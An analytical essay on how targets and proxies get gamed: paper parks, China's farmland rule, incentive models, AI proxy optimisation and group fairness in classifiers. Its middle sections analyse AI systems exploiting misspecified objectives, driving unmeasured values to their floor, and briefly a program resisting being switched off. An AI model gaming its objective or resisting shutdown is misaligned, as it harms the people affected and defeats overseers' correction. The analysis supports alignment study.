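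Protected and conserved areas covered 18.45 per cent of land and 10.03 per cent of the sea in August 2026, according to the latest official figures in Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. These totals include some places that governments do not call protected areas but that still conserve nature. Marine coverage passed 10 per cent only in April 2026, six years after the Aichi deadline, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026).

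There is less information on quality. The next table gives figures from Protected Planet's 2024 report, some as reported in The Independent's *World has made progress on protecting nature but must act faster* and Down To Earth's *DTE at COP16*.

| Per cent of the world's total | Land | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Protected or conserved | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| Protected, with an assessment of how well management works | under 5 | 1.3 |
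| Protected and connected | 8.52 | no figure |
| In reserves that are operating or actively managed | no figure | 5.7 |
| Fully or highly protected from fishing and other extraction | no figure | 2.8 |

A reserve without an assessment may still be well run, so the second row mainly shows a lack of information about management. The last row is more worrying because it means that two-thirds of the protected sea is open to more than light extraction. Some of that access may be deliberate, since the targets permit sustainable use.

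In a harsher 2026 assessment, Campaign for Nature and its partners judged only 3.5 per cent of the ocean to be effectively protected. According to Infobae's *Proteger el 30% del planeta para 2030 es posible* (2026), they found that 33 per cent of mangroves were officially protected but only 0.3 per cent effectively so. The size of that gap depends heavily on how strictly the assessors define "effectively". On land, a separate study described in Down To Earth's *30x30 target's race to protect nature slowed by extractive industry* found that oil and gas blocks overlapped with nearly 62 million hectares of protected and conserved areas.

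A paper park has a real area and a legal designation, so reporting it is not falsification. But the official who announces it may know that nothing will change there, and this is the clearest form of gaming under the area targets. A government may also create a park in good faith and then fail to fund it.

In a speech launching the 2024 report, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme warned that protecting marginal areas might add a percentage point but would do very little for biodiversity (EIN Presswire, *Progress being made on protected and conserved areas*).

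Governments are also likely to miss the area target. Before a summit in Yerevan in October 2026, the UN Secretary-General said that their current commitments would protect only 26 per cent of land and 12 per cent of the sea by 2030, according to Common Dreams' *As Biodiversity Summit Begins*. This shortfall may make governments even more tempted to choose areas they can designate quickly.

### The case for protecting remote land early

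Choosing cheap land can be good policy. In the example above, protecting a square kilometre of lowland saves 20 times as much forest as protecting a square kilometre of mountain. If the lowland costs 30 times as much, a government with a fixed budget will save more forest in the mountains. Joppa and Pfaff accept that cost could adequately explain where parks are. But nobody can tell from the percentage of land protected whether a government weighed cost against threat or considered only cost.

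Land that is safe today may also be threatened later. Suppose there is one chance in four that a road will reach the mountains, after which farmers would clear 40 per cent of the forest there too. The expected loss in the mountains rises from 2 per cent to 11.5 per cent. Protecting a square kilometre of lowland then saves only about three and a half times as much forest as protecting one in the mountains, so the mountains are the better buy if lowland costs more than three and a half times as much. Once the road is open, mountain land will probably be more expensive, and more people will have a reason to oppose a park.

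Joppa and Pfaff's results allow a rough test of this defence. If remote parks often became threatened within a few decades, older parks should show a larger benefit. For parks created before 1980, the average benefit across countries in 2000 was 6.2 percentage points after matching, compared with 5.7 for parks of all ages. In 2005 it was 8.5, compared with 7.7. The differences are in the predicted direction but small. The averages for older parks also cover fewer countries, and a threat could take longer than 25 years to arrive.

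The order in which a government protects land also matters. If it waits 20 years to protect the lowlands, 40 per cent of their forest will be gone, compared with 2 per cent in the mountains if no road reaches them. Barnes and colleagues call this risk delayed protection. They add that protected areas are nearly permanent, so a network built to maximise area will be hard to change later.

Remote land can also be valuable for other reasons. Colombia's parks are mostly high, steep and far from roads, but *Representation of Global and National Conservation Priorities by Colombia's Protected Area Network* found they contain more species-rich land than chance would predict. A government might want to keep some wilderness for its own sake. Barnes and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for wilderness, so that it does not count towards the protection of threatened habitats.

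Cost and the wish to avoid conflict explain the location of most parks better than deliberate gaming does. Baldi, Texeira and colleagues (2017) reach a similar view in *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*. The area target matters because it lets governments report parks sited this way as progress, including those that made almost no difference.

### A hectare for a hectare in China

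China set its farmland target to protect food supplies as cities spread over farmland. In 1997 the government decided to keep the country's total area of farmland steady, and the following year it wrote the "requisition-compensation balance" into the land law. *Estimate provincial-level effectiveness of the arable land requisition-compensation balance policy* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version as requiring farmland approved for building to be offset by an equal area of newly reclaimed land. By the paper's account, this version had no quality conditions, unlike Aichi Target 11. Area was also much easier to check than quality, since comparing the quality of two fields required a national system for grading farmland.

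The policy did well by area. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Cropland redistribution to marginal lands undermines environmental sustainability* that China had 138.0 million hectares of cropland in 1990 and 139.5 million in 2015. But over those 25 years the country lost 11.2 million hectares and gained 12.6 million elsewhere. About 79 per cent of the losses were in regions with high-quality land or excellent farming conditions, while about 74 per cent of the new land was of moderate or poor quality.

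The fields lost in the south-east yielded about 8.5 tonnes of grain per hectare each year. New land in the north-west yielded about 2.9 tonnes, so it took almost three hectares to replace the output of one lost hectare. Kuang and colleagues calculate that the move reduced grain production by 4.5 per cent, a loss of enough grain to feed 57 million people, while the total area of farmland hardly changed.

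Moving farmland also harmed the environment. Much of the new land had been grassland or wetland, and farmers in the dry north-west irrigated it with groundwater. Kuang and colleagues estimate that the redistribution increased irrigation water use by 34 per cent and fertiliser use by 20 per cent. The target left out these effects (an omitted attribute) and counted a hectare at the desert edge as equal to one on the river plain, despite their different yields (a wrong exchange rate).

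The replacement rule was one of several causes. The figures begin eight years before it existed. Better irrigation, a warmer and wetter climate in some oases, and the end of the agricultural tax in 2006 also encouraged farmers to expand into the north and west. But the rule gave local governments a reason to seek out new land they might otherwise have left alone.

### Further away and harder to keep

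Liu and colleagues compared the farmland built on in each province from 2000 to 2020 with all the land converted to farmland, whatever the reason. By this measure the country replaced far more area than it built on, although six of the 31 provinces fell short in the first decade and seven in the second.

Extra area did not always make up for poorer land. In Chongqing, new farmland from 2010 to 2020 could yield only 44 per cent as much per hectare as the land lost to building. It gained about 1.75 hectares for every hectare it lost, which replaced only about three-quarters of the lost capacity (1.75 × 0.44 = 0.77). Guangdong, Anhui, Zhejiang and Shanxi also met the area target while losing productive capacity.

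In the second decade, new farmland was also, on average, two to seven times as far from the nearest settlement as the farmland lost to building. Wu, Xiong and Tan (2026) point out in *Analysis of the impact of China's cropland requisition-compensation balance* that households with limited means often abandon remote fields. In most provinces, less than 70 per cent of the land that became farmland between 2000 and 2010 was still farmland in 2020.

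That last figure is uncertain because earlier checks found that the satellite maps Liu and colleagues used were right about Chinese land cover only about 80 per cent of the time. Some of the farmland gains and losses they recorded may therefore be mapping errors. Their total for new farmland over 20 years is 40.3 million hectares, more than three times what Kuang and colleagues found over 25 years. The two studies agree much better on the direction of change, with poorer land elsewhere replacing good land near cities.

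Some of this was probably gaming. According to *Projected Losses of Ecosystem Services Incurred by Reserve Resources of Cultivated Land*, some regional governments cared more about the quantity of new farmland than its quality, and ploughed land that was unsuitable or ecologically fragile. Liu and colleagues also describe a loophole. The rule did not require farmland that became forest or grassland to be replaced, so a local government could convert a field to forest and build on it some years later without replacing it. On a satellite map, this looks the same as a genuine forestry project that was later built over as a city expanded.

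Much of the decline in quality would have happened even without gaming. Builders wanted flat land near cities, which was often the best farmland, and farmers were already using most of the other good land. An honest official who had to find a new hectare would usually have had to choose land that earlier farmers had passed over.

### Rules on quality

The government began to require equal quality in 2004, using a national project to grade farmland, according to *Reclamation of Cultivated Land Reserves in Northeast China*. It later added rules on replacing paddy fields and protecting the environment.

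The quality rule does not seem to have solved the problem. In 25 of the 31 provinces, the potential yield of new farmland, relative to that of the land lost to building, was lower in 2010–2020 than in 2000–2010. By the second decade, only Shanghai's new farmland was as good as the land it had lost. Total potential production fell by 9.6 million tonnes in the first decade and 31.3 million in the second, though this includes losses from farmland that became forest or grassland. The yield estimates rely on soil, terrain and climate, so they may miss some improvements that people made to the new fields. They also cannot show how much worse the land would have been without the rule.

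Local governments also gained more freedom over where lost cropland could be replaced. At first each province had to replace its own losses. The government later allowed some replacement in other provinces, and in 2018 it moved to a national balance. This made the area target easier to meet because crowded provinces had little land left to reclaim. But *Impact of Cereal Production Displacement from Urban Expansion on Ecosystem Service Values* compared three strategies for replacing cropland and found that replacement across provinces did the most harm to natural habitats. A hectare's yield and wildlife depend on where it is. Tradable emission limits also let location vary, but they avoid this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a factory emits it.

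Liu and colleagues want the policy to cover productivity, distance, lasting use and ecological protection as well as area. If it counted only productive capacity, Chongqing would have had to add about 2.3 hectares of new farmland for each hectare it built on between 2010 and 2020. That would replace the lost food production, but it would also require people to plough more grassland and forest unless the government limited that separately. Where no good land remains, building on fewer fields may be the only way to keep both the food supply and the habitats.

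## Why optimising a partial measure drains what it leaves out

An agent that has to reach a total with as few resources as possible will choose whatever uses the fewest resources per unit of credit, and will put none into things that earn no credit. If it has to maximise a partial measure, it will, under fairly weak assumptions, reduce everything outside the measure to its lowest possible level. Whether this leaves people worse off than before depends on how well off they were at the start and how low the unmeasured things can fall.

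### The cheapest credits

Suppose an agent needs *T* credits and can earn them from several components, each with a constant cost and a fixed number of credits per unit. Let *r* be the lowest cost per credit among them. Any plan that reaches the target costs at least *r* × *T*, and it costs exactly that much only if all its credits come from components that cost *r* per credit. If one component has a lower cost per credit than all the others, an agent minimising cost earns all *T* credits from it.

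This calculation does not depend on how much anyone values the components. In the road example, a busy kilometre costs 3 and a quiet one costs 1, and each earns one credit. The council would choose only quiet roads whether the busy ones carried ten thousand cars a day or ten million.

Changing the weights can move the council from one extreme to the other. If the ministry counts a busy kilometre as 2.9 km, each credit from a busy road costs 3/2.9 = 1.03, compared with 1 from a quiet road, and the council still resurfaces only quiet roads. If the ministry counts it as 3.1 km, the cost falls to 0.97, and the council resurfaces about 32 km of busy road and no quiet road. The council would accept a mixture only at a weight of exactly 3, and then it would have no reason to prefer one mixture to another.

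The same reasoning applies to a cap. If *p* is the highest profit per unit of quota, an agent with a quota of *Q* can earn at most *p* × *Q*, and only by using the whole quota on the most profitable component. Imagine a whaling company with its own quota in blue whale units, each equal to one blue whale or two fin whales. A blue whale yields 110 barrels of oil and a fin whale 55, and each chase costs the value of 20 barrels. A unit of blue whale earns 110 − 20 = 90 barrels, while a unit of fin whale earns 2 × (55 − 20) = 70. The company uses its whole quota on blue whales, although a unit of either species contains the same amount of oil. Similarly, an agent with a cap on its average safety cost gains most by taking risks where they bring the most reward per unit of safety cost.

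Rising costs weaken these results. As blue whales become scarcer, each chase takes longer. Once a chase costs 40 barrels, a unit of either species earns 70 barrels, so the company has reason to take both. This protects blue whales only after they have become hard to find.

With a target, the agent uses more of each component until the next credit costs the same from all of them. Suppose the first quiet kilometre costs 1 and each further one costs 0.025 more than the last. After 80 km, another quiet kilometre costs as much as a busy one. A council with enough money would then resurface 80 km of quiet road and 20 km of busy road, serving 240,000 car-km a day instead of 50,000. This improvement comes from the costs alone, so if traffic on the busy roads doubled, the council would still resurface only 20 km of them.

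Even as costs rise, a target gives planners no reason to pay for work that doesn't count towards it. If the target measures only the length of road built, the cheapest plan for meeting it includes no drainage work, even if better drainage would make the road last longer.

### One measured task and one unmeasured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks when it can measure only some of them. In their model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results, and the worker decides how to divide her effort. If the tasks compete for her time, a bonus makes her put more effort into the measured tasks and less into the others.

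Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for her salary and does not mind how she divides them between preparing pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity. The school values *t* hours on either task at 10√*t*, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. Without a bonus, she agrees to spend 20 hours on each, which is worth 10√20 + 10√20 = 89 to the school. If the school pays even a small bonus for test results, she loses money for every hour she spends on curiosity, so she puts all her time into test preparation. Even if the bonus were large enough to get her to work 45 hours a week, her work would be worth only 67 to the school. She would have to work 80 hours to match the original 89. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the school can measure test results perfectly.

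A teacher who has her own view of how to divide her time will respond less sharply to a bonus. Suppose she again starts with 20 hours on each task, but each hour that a bonus adds to test preparation takes only half an hour from curiosity. A weak bonus that leads to 40 hours of preparation and 10 of curiosity raises the value to 95. A stronger one that leads to 60 hours of preparation and none of curiosity lowers it to 77. The weak bonus is now better, and the best bonus would be weaker still if the school also counted its expense and the strain of a longer week.

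Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it. This helps explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of a job well. An employer can also split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with a strong incentive and the rest to someone else.

The problem arises only when the tasks compete. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the first can help both. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, for example, extra reading lessons may have helped pupils with science.

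### Effort that shows up in several measures

An evaluator may not need to observe effort directly if the effort it wants improves several measures at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, modelled an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features these actions raise, such as marks, and publishes a rule for turning them into a score. The agent chooses the actions that give it the highest score.

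In one of their examples, a teacher sets a test and homework. A pupil can raise both marks by studying, or only one by cheating on the test or copying the homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If the test counts for 80 per cent of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2, so the pupil cheats. If the two marks count equally, an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5 points, so the pupil studies. Studying is best as long as neither mark counts for more than two-thirds of the grade.

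The teacher cannot rely on this if cheating becomes easier. Suppose an hour of either cheating or copying now adds 5 points. A pupil who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 points on each mark, which is more than an hour of studying adds to either, so no choice of weights can make studying the better option. A more complicated formula would not help either, as long as higher marks never lead to a lower grade.

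Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if an agent cannot improve the features by shifting effort away from what the evaluator wants, some rule will induce the wanted effort, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. To find the right weights, the evaluator must know how each action affects each feature. The proof also assumes that agents choose perfectly in their own interest.

A school system could not stop teachers neglecting weak pupils by changing how it rewarded the pass rate. Moving an hour of teaching from a pupil far below the pass mark to one just below it raises the pass rate, so no rule based on that rate alone will lead a teacher who cares only about her reward to help both equally. A second measure would help only if neglecting the weaker pupil made that measure worse.

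### An agent with no stopping point

A council can stop once it has resurfaced 100 km, but a program that ranks videos to increase watch time has no such stopping point. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses agents of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy that a robot optimises. The person wants more of every attribute, but each uses up some of a limited resource and has a minimum value. The robot gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the proxy without limit.

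Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy will be at its floor. If one of these attributes were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the proxy. The robot could then use that resource to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its highest level.

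The proof holds regardless of how the robot searches or why it was built. It does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this state might even be the best possible, if the attributes outside the proxy matter little enough.

The model's example is a content-recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high at first.

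The table shows a possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises value, because the robot gives up only about 0.3 units of diversity or well-being for each unit of revenue or engagement it gains. Value peaks when all four attributes reach 5 and the trade is one for one. By the time revenue and engagement reach 7, the robot gives up seven units for each one it gains, and the trade keeps getting worse. The proxy rises throughout, and when it reaches 96 per cent of its maximum, value has fallen back to its starting level. All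 the net harm therefore comes from the last 4 per cent.

### How much people can lose

In this example, value falls from 17.6 to 14.1 and no further. If it had started at 12, the same process would have left people better off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes value below a given level, however low. The first is that continually changing the world in the same direction must eventually produce a state that is either impossible or worse than that level, even if the floors are ignored. Roughly, more of one thing must at some point stop being worth what people give up for it. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or uses more of the resource than the last. The second condition is that at least one attribute outside the proxy has a low enough floor.

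The first condition is both necessary and sufficient for the general result. Without it, an agent could optimise some proxies for ever while overall value kept returning to a tolerable level.

An example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates the second condition better than the recommendation example does. In the recommendation example, pushing diversity below zero would use up more of the resource instead of freeing it, because the square of a negative number is positive. Neth's example has two goods, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. Their sum is the overall value, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only *x*. If *y* cannot fall below zero, optimisation ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0, for a value of about 4.25. If *y* could fall to −100, the robot would destroy 100 units of beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness, raising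 *x* to about 4.32 and lowering the overall value to about −96.

Neth, a philosopher, argues that the condition on feasible and valuable states is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because it can hold whether value falls or rises. In his example with a floor of zero, the condition holds wherever the process starts, but value falls from 6 to 4.25 if *x* and *y* both start at 3, and rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2.

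The condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest possible level. If value could never fall below zero, every feasible state would be worth at least zero, and without floors those states would extend downwards for ever. But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we map every value in the example onto a scale from 0 to 1, keeping the states in the same order, the condition fails, although the robot follows the same path and people still prefer the same states.

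One of Neth's two replacements, Minimal Balance, requires that in every best feasible state, at least one attribute outside the proxy is above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the starting state. In his example, a process that raises the value from 4 to 4.25 still ends about 2.4 below the best value of about 6.6.

The Actual Balance condition requires some attribute outside the proxy to start above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor to be worse than the starting state. If it holds, the first theorem guarantees that complete optimisation will leave people worse off than before. The condition needs only a ranking of states, not a precise measure of their value, so it also applies to scales with a lowest level.

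The recommendation system narrowly satisfies Actual Balance, since its initial value is 17.6 and the best state without any diversity is worth 17.3. But a proxy can do harm even when Actual Balance fails. If all four attributes start at 4, with a value of 16, designers could give up either diversity or well-being alone and still do better than at the start. A robot that maximises revenue and engagement gives up both, and value falls to 14.1.

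Neth also points out that these results describe where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. An agent that runs out of time or money may stop while it is still doing good.

### Holding attributes fixed and changing the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to prevent the robot from changing anything outside the proxy, so that every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the recommendation example, however, this makes the robot useless. At the start, diversity and well-being account for 92 of the 100 units of resource, and the other 8 are already divided in the best way between revenue and engagement. The robot could help only if some of the resource were unused, or if revenue and engagement were badly balanced. In practice, designers would also have to stop it from changing a long list of things they might not be able to name.

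The other remedy is to check on the robot regularly and change its proxy or switch it off. This does not work if the robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, because the designers' safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up the other attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

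The designers can then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that add the most value per unit of resource. At the start, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should switch the robot off. This works only if they check often enough to keep up with the robot's changes to the world. Governments were far too slow to drop the blue whale unit, which they kept for more than 25 years.

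Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. In the recommendation example, the designers could begin with revenue and diversity. The robot would move these from 2 and 6.78 to 5 each, raising value from 17.6 to 18.8. If they then did the same with engagement and well-being, value would reach its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated rounds lead to the best outcome, provided that returns do not increase and the costs meet a similar condition.

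Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the information this requires. The second round above includes community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves describe as extremely hard to measure. To calculate sensitivities, designers would also need to know how much each attribute contributes to overall value.

He finds a simpler rule more plausible, in which people use the best proxy they have, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better one. They need to know only whether overall value is rising or falling. In the table, designers who stopped the robot when revenue and engagement reached 6 would have ended only half a unit below the peak. But the rule can fail if harm appears long after the change that caused it, if people blame the proxy for a decline that has another cause, or if a program resists being switched off.

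Designers could instead limit what the agent can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study AI systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system would cause a catastrophe, while one that behaved simply or at random would be safe. Under those conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. They also observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign.

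### Counting everything at the wrong rates

A proxy can fail even if it counts every attribute that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise whenever any of the attributes rises but may trade one attribute for another at a rate people would reject.

Their result concerns the frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Suppose the possible amounts of all the attributes are limited. By Theorem 6.1, there is then a tradeoff proxy whose optimisation eventually pushes expected value down to *η* or below if and only if people value some state on the frontier at *η* or less. Counting every attribute therefore prevents waste, because the agent always ends up on the frontier, but it could end up at the frontier's worst point.

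They give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant. It has accurate figures for meals served and customers' satisfaction, and its value function rises with both. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients and serve fewer, better meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. A tradeoff proxy includes everything the owner values but sets the wrong exchange rate between meals and satisfaction. Under some of these proxies, the best choice is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

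In the recommendation example, the total value of states on the frontier ranges from 20 down to 10, and it is 10 when the whole resource goes to one attribute. A proxy that counts all four attributes could therefore do more harm than one that counts only revenue and engagement, which leads to a total value of 14.1. For example, if designers gave revenue a weight of 100 and each other attribute a weight of 1, the robot would end with about 10 units of revenue and 0.1 of each of the others, for a total value of 10.3.

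A smaller mistake would do much less damage. With weights of 2 for revenue and engagement and 1 for diversity and well-being, the final value would be 19.0, only 5 per cent below the best. In the road example, however, changing the weight of a busy kilometre from 2.9 to 3.1 replaced one extreme plan with the other. The harm an error does depends on the trade-offs as well as its size. The recommendation system's trade-offs get steadily worse as it moves towards an extreme, while the council's costs are constant.

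Small errors can also build up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that receives a large reward for reaching its goal, then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The designer mistakenly gives it a twentieth of that reward for each step it spends at an intermediate stage. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points but the agent can reach it only once every 100 steps, an average of one point a step. Staying at the intermediate stage earns five points a step, so the agent never goes on to the goal.

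Cross and colleagues show that harmful proxies exist, but not that they are likely. In another of their examples, a system controls two sets of railway switches that send each of two trains straight on or make it turn. If both trains turn, they crash. The system could value three of the four combinations exactly as people do and still rank the crash highest. They prove a similar result for a world that varies continuously by adding a very narrow spike to people's values at the worst state. Tests on a sample of states would almost always miss the spike, but they describe this proxy as not particularly natural. To estimate the risk, they would need to know which value functions training tends to produce, which their model does not include. They recommend research into systems that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose from a range of high-scoring actions instead of always taking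 the best one.

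## Classifiers that are fair or accurate only on average

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as borrowers who will or will not repay a loan. Engineers usually train one by adjusting it to minimize its average error on a set of examples. The average does not depend on whose cases the classifier gets wrong, so a classifier can fail often in a small group and still score well. Training to minimize the error of the group with the highest error has reduced such failures considerably where researchers knew the groups in advance. Checking fairness across many overlapping groups catches some failures that checking a few broad categories would miss, but it is harder to do reliably.

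### What an average error allows

Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs are of an unusual kind. Model A misclassifies 10 ordinary photographs and 6 unusual ones, while model B misclassifies 20 ordinary ones and 1 unusual one. Training that minimises average error selects A, which makes 16 mistakes to B's 21, although A fails on 60 per cent of the unusual photographs and B on only 10 per cent.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on three datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For one of them, Waterbirds, they placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a neural network classified 97.3 per cent of new images correctly, but only 60.0 per cent for the combination of bird and background on which it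 did worst. If that combination was waterbirds on land, about 1.2 per cent of the images, its errors lowered the average by only about half a percentage point.

The other two datasets gave similar results. In one, the network classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark from images of their faces, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Its accuracy was 94.8 per cent on average but 41.1 per cent in the worst group. In the other, the network classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually appeared in contradictions, and accuracy was 82.5 per cent on average but 65.7 per cent in the worst group.

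In each case an irrelevant feature, such as the background, usually predicted the correct label. A network that relied on that feature did well on most images but badly on the few where it predicted the wrong label.

### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions, across all examples, so larger groups count for more. Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses. It gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so their examples have more influence on the next adjustment to the network. The method requires a group label for every training image, but not for the images the network classifies later.

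On its own, this made little difference on two of the three datasets. Large networks can fit every training example, so the training loss in every group was already close to zero, and the failures appeared only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which prevents a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either stopped training early or increased the penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000 for the birds and 1,000 for the faces.

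The table shows accuracy on new images, in per cent.

| Dataset and regularisation | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Birds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Birds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Faces, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
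| Faces, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Faces, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Strong regularisation made ordinary training worse for the rare groups. With the strong penalty, the bird network classified 97.6 per cent of its training images correctly, but only 35.7 per cent of those in the worst group. It could no longer fit every image, and errors in a rare group lowered the average least. Errors therefore shifted to the rare groups, where the average barely reflected them, much as a teacher might move hours away from pupils who will not pass. With standard regularisation, the network fitted the rare images too, so shifting errors onto them would not have improved its training score. That score did not measure how well the network would do on new images of the same kind.

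Group DRO with regularisation worked much better, although not every kind helped. On the sentence task, a stronger penalty had no effect or made results worse, but with early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0 to 77.7 per cent.

A simpler remedy is to give each rare example more weight and still minimise the average loss. On the bird task, this reached 88.0 per cent accuracy in the worst group, close to group DRO's 91.4. On the sentence task, it reached only 64.8 per cent, against 77.7 for group DRO, and did slightly worse than ordinary training. The network apparently fitted the rare group at the expense of the others.

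Sometimes minimising a weighted average of group losses cannot select the model with the lowest worst-group loss, whatever the weights. Suppose three models have losses of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6 on two groups. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But under any weights that add up to one, its weighted average is 0.6, while the first or the second has a weighted average of at most 0.5, so minimising the average never selects the third.

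### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO depends on someone knowing which groups matter. In supplementary experiments, it could still protect the worst group when the group labels were imperfect. Later methods try to use fewer labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts eight earlier methods by how much labeling they need. Group DRO needs group labels for all its training data, four others need them only for a validation set (the examples used to choose between models), and the remaining three, including ordinary training, need none.

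Researchers still usually test such methods on groups they already know about. For most of its datasets, including Waterbirds and the celebrity faces, the 2026 study reports the lowest accuracy across predefined groups. A method that does well on these tests handles a known shortcut without being given information about it, which is useful, but it may still miss a group that nobody has thought of.

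The shortage of examples also makes it hard to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several ways of correcting networks that rely on shortcuts. On one dataset, accuracy averaged across groups was 51.3 per cent before correction, 56.3 with group DRO and 79.6 with a method that uses no group labels. But some results varied erratically, most likely because the validation sets contained only two examples from each minority group, so the measured accuracy for such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

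Reducing a network's reliance on the shortcut may not be enough either. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which the background matches the class in every training example. Worst-group error then depends on how much the classifier relies on the background and how much it relies on the features that define the class, so training has to reduce the first and increase the second. The paper acknowledges that a perfect match is an extreme assumption. Even Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

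### Fair to each sex and race, unfair to every combination

A classifier can also satisfy a fairness rule for several broad groups by offsetting one unfair decision with another. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population with equal numbers of men and women and of black and white people, where sex and race are independent.

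| Per cent accepted | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Women | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Both sexes | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A classifier can accept everybody from two of the four combinations of sex and race and nobody from the other two, yet have equal acceptance rates when checked by sex and then by race. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one side. Similarly, schools judged on subgroup pass rates could meet the target for a group while neglecting its weakest members.

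This kind of gaming need not be deliberate. A learner that minimises error subject to equal rates across sexes and across races can make any decisions that keep those rates equal, including ones that favour black men and disadvantage black women. This is closer to exploiting the average than the bird network's failures under standard regularisation were, because better treatment of one group directly offsets worse treatment of another.

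No classifier that makes mistakes can have equal rates for every possible group, because someone could always define a group as the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race and sex. There can still be an enormous number of these groups, since 18 yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 combinations of answers.

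### The learner and the auditor

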